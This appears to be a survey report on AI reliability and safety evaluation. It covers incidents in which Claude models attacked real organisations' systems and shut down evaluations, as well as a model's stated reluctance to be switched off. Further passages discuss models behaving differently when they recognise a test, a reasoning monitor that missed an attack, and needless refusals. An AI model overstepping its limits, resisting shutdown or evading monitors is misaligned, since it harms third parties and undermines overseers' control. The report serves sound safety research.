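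Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, besides shutting down evaluations, used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' login details. It also reports that Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

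In the system card for the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after a series of cybersecurity incidents. These incidents show in unusual detail how an agent can have evidence of danger and still go ahead.

### Real systems that Claude models treated as simulated

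Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, first disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had occurred in January. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

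The July report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In a longer September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It identified biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

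The three incidents that Anthropic studied in detail involved different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable over the network. The model almost never questioned this assumption. An internal research model did investigate whether the internet was real, but misread the results and concluded that it was working on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it finally discovered its mistake.

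Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it gained access to a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept returning to the idea that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Several times it responded to such evidence by noting that its next step would work either way, though the attack would do harm only if the systems were real.

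To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic restarted them from points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when added clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when there were clearer signs that the environment was real, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

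Another experiment suggests that pursuing the task distorted Mythos 5's judgement. Anthropic showed each result that the model had seen during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so Mythos 5 could often interpret the evidence correctly when it was not partway through an attack. A check in a new session may therefore help, as it did in some of the confidence experiments described earlier.

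The model's beliefs are harder to determine. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Analyses of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But even a sincere belief that the systems were not real would not have justified the attack. With a 5% chance that they were real and $1 million of damage if they were, the expected loss was $50,000, far more than the cost of stopping to ask.

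Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had intentionally given it internet access, so the configuration mistake does not account for this incident.

Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, engaged in the behaviours at issue about 30% of the time. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger. But the models in the original incidents wrongly stated the same thing, so the figure may still indicate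 a real risk.

Biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's released models, and Mythos 5 did unusually badly on the related tests, so the incidents do not show that more capable models reason with more bias. Tests can miss a serious failure, as they did here. Anthropic had never run an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the situation was real and had no permitted solution, and its tests before release did not indicate that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

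Not every monitor could have made up for the missed warning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### Tests that developers design and models recognise

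Most of these results come from companies testing their own products. OpenAI reports that, on its internal benchmark for computer use, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1 and 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models. The two claims concern different models, but each company chose the tests on which its own model did better.

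OpenAI ran its benchmark during Astra's training, so the results may have influenced that training. The comparison still includes a result unfavorable to OpenAI, since the two percentages together imply that Fable 5.1 caused fewer than half as many unintended outcomes as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until Astra.

Outside testers have less time and test fewer behaviours. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that it tested only a narrow range of behaviour. A more thorough investigation began only after the Anthropic incidents had caused harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has an initial eight weeks to conduct it, with wide access to records and employees.

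A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's lead, although unstated suspicion still could.

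A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment. A model that attacks only targets it correctly recognises as simulated would do badly in the UK institute's test but cause no harm outside it. However, this defence depends on the model's ability to tell a simulation from reality, and that ability failed in Anthropic's incidents.

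### More work for safer agents

Even an accurate test doesn't measure how many tasks a model will be given, which affects the total number of failures, as in the server example. Based on the rates of serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra would cause more serious failures than Sol if it were given more than about 2.1 times as many tasks.

Such an increase is plausible. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works through the night can do many more tasks than one that a person starts and watches, and nobody may be awake when it asks for approval.

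Each failure can also become more severe. Suppose a company replaces Sol with Astra, gives it the same number of tasks and lets it manage live customer databases instead of test copies. If the average serious failure then costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, expected damage rises almost fivefold despite the lower failure rate. Reducing the agent's access would limit that damage even if the model became no more careful.

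## Tasks on which larger models or longer reasoning did worse

Performance on some tests falls as developers add compute, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. For example, longer reasoning made models overconfident about obscure facts. In a closely related result, models abstained less often after reasoning training. Waiting for bigger models will not fix a weakness that keeps growing with compute, but in several of the best-known cases the trend did not continue in newer models.

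### Larger models that gave more false answers

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that earlier studies found larger models gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and showed more social bias on BBQ, a test of stereotypes. TruthfulQA asks, for instance, whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Larger models probably give more false answers because pretraining teaches them to predict what people write, which includes many misconceptions. A small model that has learned little about knuckles may give a vague answer that isn't false, while a larger one can repeat the myth.

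The Inverse Scaling Prize contest gathered more tasks on which larger models did worse. Analyses of these tasks found that larger models may imitate undesirable patterns from their training text. For example, if a user asks for a familiar proverb with a different last word, a larger model may be more likely to write the usual ending because it has memorised the proverb more thoroughly. Larger models may also follow a misleading cue in the prompt. If the answer to every worked example is "yes", a model that is good at spotting patterns may keep answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

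When researchers tested even larger models, performance on many of the prize tasks began to rise again. Medium-sized models may be just capable enough to pick up the misleading cue but unable to work out, as larger models can, that it does not apply. A decline across the tested sizes therefore does not reliably predict how larger models will perform.

The trend on TruthfulQA also reversed. Larger models had initially given less truthful answers, but *Safetywashing* found in 2024 that more capable models gave more truthful ones. Training to follow instructions cannot be the whole reason, because the trend also held among base models. Some models may have learned the answers from copies of the test, which had been public for years. On BBQ, more capable models did only slightly better.

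Gema and colleagues tested reasoning models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse, and found that accuracy hardly fell as the reasoning grew longer. They conclude that adding parameters and adding reasoning cause different failures. They had to design new tasks to find ones on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

### Counting an apple and an orange

The researchers tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned.

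The simplest new task begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Between the two sentences, the researchers put one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code that seem to offer another way of counting. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

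The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the forced version, they told the Claude and open models how hard to think, with keywords ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and gave them a token limit. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings. In the natural version, they said nothing about length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then compared accuracy between ranks across all the questions.

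The natural version compares answers to the same questions, so long answers can't do worse just because they came from harder questions. But confusion may make a model write more, in which case the length did not cause the error. The forced version is a better test of cause, although the requested limit only modestly affected how much the models wrote. The instruction may also have influenced the answers directly, since asking a model to "ultrathink" a question about two pieces of fruit suggests that the question contains a trick.

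Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with mathematical distractors and about 80% with code in the forced version. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not fall in the forced version, but in the natural version with five mathematical distractors, it dropped from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less with mathematical distractors, perhaps partly because it wrote less. With code distractors, o3 was less accurate overall but improved with more reasoning effort.

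The written reasoning indicates that the models were distracted at first, then considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors, so they had often found the right answer and discarded it. They tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible when a user includes only what is relevant. Further checking made these answers worse, whereas in Tsui's blind spot a model fails to correct a wrong statement in its own text.

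Gema and colleagues suspected that models also judge a question's difficulty by its style, so they wrote 812 trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles. One is based on the birthday paradox. It describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, and the task is to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often pointed out the resemblance to the paradox and began applying its complicated solution. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, presumably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

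### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

In another task, which used real data, the models had to predict students' grades, from 0 to 10, using facts such as their hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the grades, and the other facts were much less informative. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. It is easy to argue plausibly that tiredness harms schoolwork, and nothing in the prompt contradicts that argument.

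Worked examples largely solved the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model predicted better, and reasoning length stopped making much difference for nearly all of them. The models found the most similar students in the examples and based their predictions on those students' grades. This fits the finding that reconsidering an answer helps with a misconception only if it brings in new information, since the examples gave the models facts to test their theories about sleep against.

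The last main task consisted of 200 logic puzzles in which the solver deduces, for example, where the designer stands in a row of people. The puzzles correspond to grids of 5×5 to 8×8 cells. At about 100 tokens per deduction, filling in the 64 cells of the largest grid takes about 6,400 tokens, so the limit of about 16,000 gave the models enough room to solve the puzzles.

When the models chose their own length, their longer solutions to these puzzles were less accurate. In the shortest solutions, the models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they tried one arrangement after another and repeatedly expressed doubt about deductions they had already made. Such doubt looks like self-verification, but it did not help these models find the answer. In this task, it is particularly unclear whether the extra length caused the errors or resulted from them, because a model that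 makes an early mistake will run into contradictions and need more words to deal with them.

The table summarises the results for the three models that Gema and colleagues describe in most detail. It leaves out the version of the grades task with worked examples.

| Task | Length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Forced | Worse | Stable | No clear decline |
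| | Natural | Worse | Mostly stable | Much worse |
| Counting, code distractors | Forced | Worse | Better | No clear change |
| | Natural | Worse | Mixed | No clear change |
| Grades, no examples | Forced | Worse | Unclear | Partly worse |
| | Natural | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Logic puzzles | Forced | Better, then worse, then better | Mostly unclear | Worse |
| | Natural | Worse | Worse | Much worse |

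Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning on most tasks, while o3 clearly did worse in only one row. Some of the other six models also went against the trend. Qwen3-32B predicted grades better with more reasoning in the forced version. The harm therefore depends on the model as well as the task, which suggests that training can prevent much of it. The researchers built the tasks to find this effect, so the tasks are not a fair sample of what people ask. They show that longer reasoning can hurt on easy questions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

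### Asking models whether they mind being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a model would accept changes to itself. On most sets, reasoning length made little or no consistent difference. The clearest exception was a set on the wish to survive. In one question, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that.

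The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers indicating willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% with the longest reasoning. The share for o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being turned off. With a reasoning limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote about "a deep reluctance" to stop interacting with people, though it often added that this might be only a simulated response.

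These questionnaire answers may not predict what a model would do if someone actually tried to replace it. The format also exaggerates the change, because a model that writes several paragraphs about mixed feelings still has to pick one of two options. The researchers chose this set for closer study because its trend was clear, but nine models and 15 sets give 135 possible trends, and a few would probably look clear by chance.

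The result still matters for testing, because developers who question a model only with reasoning turned off may get a stock denial that disappears at higher reasoning settings. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend running safety tests across the full range of reasoning lengths.

### Errors that change from one run to the next

Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. Statisticians separate the two by splitting error into bias and variance. Suppose an agent estimates the same quantity many times. If t is the true value, x is one estimate and m is the average estimate, then

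average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the agent is off on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its estimates differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

An incoherence of 0% means the agent makes exactly the same error each time, and 100% means its errors cancel out on average.

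The table applies this to two hypothetical agents that estimate how many gigabytes a clean-up will free. The true figure is 100, and each agent gives each of its two estimates half the time.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 85 or 95 | 92 or 100 |
| Average estimate | 90 | 96 |
| Squared bias | 100 | 16 |
| Variance | 25 | 16 |
| Total error | 125 | 32 |
| Incoherence | 20% | 50% |

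Total error falls by about three-quarters, while incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

In every task and frontier model that researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and taking actions. This may be because longer runs allow more chance variation, and a small difference in an early step can change the rest of the work. The effect of size varied between experiments, but in several settings the larger, more capable models were more incoherent than the smaller ones. Greater scale alone therefore seems unlikely to remove this kind of failure.

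A model that systematically pursues a goal its developers did not intend would make consistent errors, so its bias would be large. If most error comes from variance, the researchers expect failures to look more like industrial accidents, in which a system does something senseless at a bad moment. They infer that work on faulty rewards and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

Critics object to defining incoherence as a share of error, because that share can rise even when a model behaves more consistently than before. In the table, the new agent is better than the old one in every respect, and its estimates are closer together. Its incoherence rises only because its bias has fallen faster than its variance.

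The definition causes more trouble when an outcome is simply a failure or not. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 5% of runs. Score each of those runs as 1 and every other run as 0, which is also the ideal score. The average is 0.05, so the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Incoherence is 0.0475 / 0.05 = 95%. In general, if an agent fails in a share p of its runs,

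incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

On this scale, any rare failure counts as highly incoherent, even if the agent planned it carefully. An agent that covered up a mistake in one run out of 20 would also score 95%. High incoherence is therefore weak evidence that a model has no unintended goals, because the model may pursue them only occasionally.

Question difficulty could also explain why long reasoning and incoherent errors occur together, even if neither causes the other. Models write more about harder questions and are more likely to guess on them, which makes their answers vary. Comparing long and short answers to the same question, as Gema and colleagues did when they measured accuracy, avoids this problem.

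Separating bias from variance still helps in deciding how to catch errors. Averaging four independent estimates divides the variance by four but does not change the bias. The new agent's total error would fall from 32 to 20, but the old agent's would fall only from 125 to about 106. Asking again therefore reduces errors that vary between attempts but does little to correct a misconception. An agent can compare several plans before it acts, but averaging cannot undo an action it has already taken, such as a deletion.

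### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, measures this kind of inconsistency in current models. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. In one question, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

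Kelly and colleagues also report a stricter score, under which a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in every repeated attempt. Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question, or count a success if any of several attempts is right.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a test of 18 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% on the lenient measure, which allows four attempts. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

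The best models can evidently do these tasks, since they always succeed at least once, although some of those successes may be lucky guesses. Each family has four variants with four attempts each, so passing it takes 16 right answers. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 0.97^16 = 61% of families. The leading models passed far more than that, so most of their errors must come from a minority of questions on which they are unreliable. A model that could identify those questions could use that to decide when to check its answers.

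The score counts families of questions, and one wrong answer fails a family, so Rojas overstates the problem in taking the top score to mean that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues also selected the original questions for difficulty. They included a question only if at least one of five models released earlier got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers found such a failure absurd. The score therefore doesn't measure the failure rate on easy questions in general.

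The selection of questions may also have affected the ranking slightly. Of the five earlier models, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that only an OpenAI model found hard was less likely to be included. However, the researchers keep 432 of the 544 questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Humanity's First Exam offers some evidence that longer reasoning no longer hurts on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results, but by far less on questions about images than on those about text and symbols. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the most common as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and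 miscounting objects (23%). A model that has misread an image can't correct the mistake by reasoning from that misreading.

On simple text questions, these newer models benefit from longer reasoning, which hurt Claude Opus 4's performance when it counted fruit. The two results are compatible because Gema and colleagues added misleading material to their tasks, and few of the exam's questions need to contain any. The comparison suggests that the harm comes more from distraction than from length.

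Small error rates matter more for agents, which take many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 23-step job slightly less than half the time. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so their success also depends on how well they check their work.

### How long a documented weakness lasts

Companies replace their models every few months, so a published failure may soon apply only to models that nobody uses. To test how long such findings remain true, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period.

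| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the effect or less remains) | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing names of software packages, yielding to jailbreaks, judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference, judges' preference for their own answers, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

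In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, the recent models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. However, whether a claim counts as expired depends on the overall trend, so an expired claim can still hold for individual models.

Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, published in the Russian magazine TechInsider, that almost half of the AI weaknesses practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. The tendency to reason for too long about simple arithmetic faded within about six weeks, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

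The 16-month average covers only the 22 claims that expired, so it doesn't measure how long a newly discovered weakness can be expected to last. The other 28 claims had not expired, and some may last for many years. The same article reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication. Queen and Zou summarize that most claims had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months. Together, these figures suggest that a typical weakness soon shrinks but takes more than two years to disappear, if it ever does.

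The sample may also make weaknesses look more short-lived than they are, because developers embarrassed by a widely cited failure can train their next model on that task. Lesser-known failures may last longer. The effects of size, reasoning effort and training also can't be separated in these trends.

Slow publication adds to the problem. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 journal article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The inverse-scaling results of Gema and colleagues also come from models that have since been replaced. Five of the nine claims about reasoning that Queen and Zou tested had expired, so the exact percentages for Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 probably no longer describe the leading models.

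### Flattery and favouring one's own answers

The failures that have since disappeared were mostly in task skills, such as arithmetic and finding a fact in a long document, which developers measure directly. The failures that persisted or grew mostly concern preferences and judgment, which affect ordinary benchmark scores less. This is what one would expect if training improves a skill mainly when the score depends on it.

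Only a narrow form of sycophancy grew, in which a model praises a piece of work more if the user has said that they like it. Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception expired, including the claim that models abandon a correct answer under pressure. Praising a user's poem doesn't lower a model's accuracy the way giving up a correct answer does, and users may even reward it. Губайловский writes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it admired all their ideas, and that the company blamed its reliance on users' immediate ratings.

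The growth in judges' self-preference bears more directly on self-verification. Developers often use one model to grade the work of others, and such a judge tends to favour answers it wrote itself. Some of that preference may be deserved if a newer model's answers are better. But Jin and colleagues found that models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. A developer who replaces human graders with the latest model could therefore get a more capable judge that is also more likely to accept its own mistakes.

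## What happens when the skills are trained directly

The three skills may lag behind task skill because they are hard to learn, or because training seldom rewards them. Researchers can test these explanations by rewarding a safety skill directly in one model and measuring what changes. If a modest amount of training produces a large gain, the skill was probably not hard for the model to learn.

### A reward for honest confidence

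Ordinary reasoning training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is p whatever confidence it states, so nothing discourages it from always claiming to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

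reward = y − (q − y)²

Averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true probability. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model says 60% and 0.20 if it says 100%. This reward requires the model to estimate p itself, whereas the penalty threshold for guessing that Kalai and colleagues propose requires it only to judge whether p is above a set level.

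A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but it can be so large that an uncertain model gets more reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy guessing task, a model trained with this penalty did so almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with 0% accuracy. The same thing happened on real questions when the researchers rewarded calibration alone.

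The main experiments compared copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B trained with and without the Brier penalty. One pair learned from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The researchers removed one or both of the needed passages from two-thirds of the training questions. The other pair learned from mathematics problems. The last column of the table averages over tests on other material.

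| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| | Correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

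Training for correctness alone lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the training subject, but only because accuracy rose. An accuracy of 63.0% with an ECE of 0.37 implies an average confidence of about 100%, and an AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. The calibration reward made the confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy.

Extra reasoning improved calibration much less than training with a calibration reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, it wrote more than twice as much, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

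The benefit was smaller in the newer Qwen3-8B. Compared with training for correctness alone, the calibration reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised its AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58.

### Training a model only to check

Chen and colleagues, who found that learning to solve problems did not reliably improve self-verification, also tried the reverse by training self-verification directly. A Qwen2.5 chat model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a program compared the answers with the answer key. The model then judged whether its solutions were correct and was rewarded only for correct verdicts. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that a model could not score well by approving everything. They dropped problems on which every attempt had failed.

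The table compares these models with copies trained for the same number of steps only to solve problems. Solving accuracy is averaged over six mathematics tests. The verdicts are on a fixed set of solutions from another model. Length is measured in tokens.

| Parameters | Trained to | Solving accuracy | Correct verdicts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solve | 20.2% | 46.0% | 1,604 |
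| | Check | 21.7% | 62.3% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | Solve | 28.5% | 55.2% | 3,273 |
| | Check | 29.5% | 65.7% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | Solve | 38.9% | 68.8% | 4,458 |
| | Check | 38.4% | 69.5% | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models trained to check notice and correct mistakes as they work, instead of going through checks that change nothing. To test this, they planted mistakes in half-finished solutions and had models continue from there. The model trained to check recovered significantly more often, while training to solve helped only slightly. The experiment resembles Tsui's test of whether models correct errors in their own replies, and its results suggest that training can make models less likely to miss such errors.

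Matching the models trained to solve is sometimes easy, however, because that training can add little. On four of the tests, the researchers had each version of the smallest model answer every question 32 times and took the most common answer. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the model trained to solve 23.4% and the model trained to check 25.1%. Learning to check therefore improved problem-solving by only about two points. It made a larger difference to how useful the model's verdicts were. When the researchers combined the vote with each model's verdicts on its own answers, the average fell by almost a point for the first two models and rose by 1.5 points for the one trained to check.

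The advantage in checking also shrank with size. Training on verdicts beat training on solutions by 16 percentage points in the smallest model, 11 in the middle one and less than 1 in the largest. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to check another model's solutions almost as well by learning to solve problems as it did through direct training. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that much larger models need separate training to check their work.

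### Teaching a small model to say what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. In one problem, the model is told that cos(arctan x) = x and asked to find x² + y, but y is never defined. A useful reply points this out.

The model first imitated 4,600 worked examples written by the larger DeepSeek-V3. It then went through reinforcement learning on a mix of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, it received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference. On an answerable one, the reward was 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for declining to answer.

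| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Same model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
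| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The untrained model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. After training, it declined unanswerable questions more than three times as often as answerable ones. It also declined unanswerable questions more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. The version trained without unanswerable questions, and so never rewarded for abstaining, was the most accurate of the 3-billion-parameter models but almost never declined.

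Abstain-R1 answered ten percentage points fewer of the answerable questions correctly than the model trained without unanswerable questions, and it needlessly declined a fifth of them. Liang and colleagues report that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true in comparison with the untrained model.

The models had much of this ability before training. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced about 85% of the improvement in declining unanswerable questions. Without the examples, the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 declined 9%, 47% and 57% of these questions. With them, the figures were 59%, 46% and 66%, so the rate no longer rose consistently with size. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore be a difference in default behavior.

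The reward trains a model to recognise defective questions more than gaps in its own knowledge. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a guess scores at least 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. The main test also came from the same sources as the training examples. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer rose by 59 percentage points on that test, but by only 10 and 9 points on two outside tests.

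### Confidence that follows consistency

A model that learns to report its confidence may be learning to recognise its errors, or it may be learning something simpler that usually goes along with being right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this in ten small open models. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers trained each model on some topics and tested it on others.

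Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, though by then the researchers were reading the prediction from the model's internal activity instead of its words. They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

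In Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on new medical topics, such as ophthalmology, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which closely resemble the harder multiplications and easy additions used in training. When models trained on arithmetic were given questions about science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency. Across all the tests, predictions moved closer to consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

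Consistency can't reveal an error that a model makes confidently. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Accuracy predicted from consistency will be high in both cases. Yax and colleagues found this pattern on unfamiliar topics, where the trained models strongly overestimated their accuracy on many questions that they reliably got wrong. They argue that a false belief held as firmly as a true one may produce the same internal signal, so a model may be unable to detect such errors from its own internal signals.

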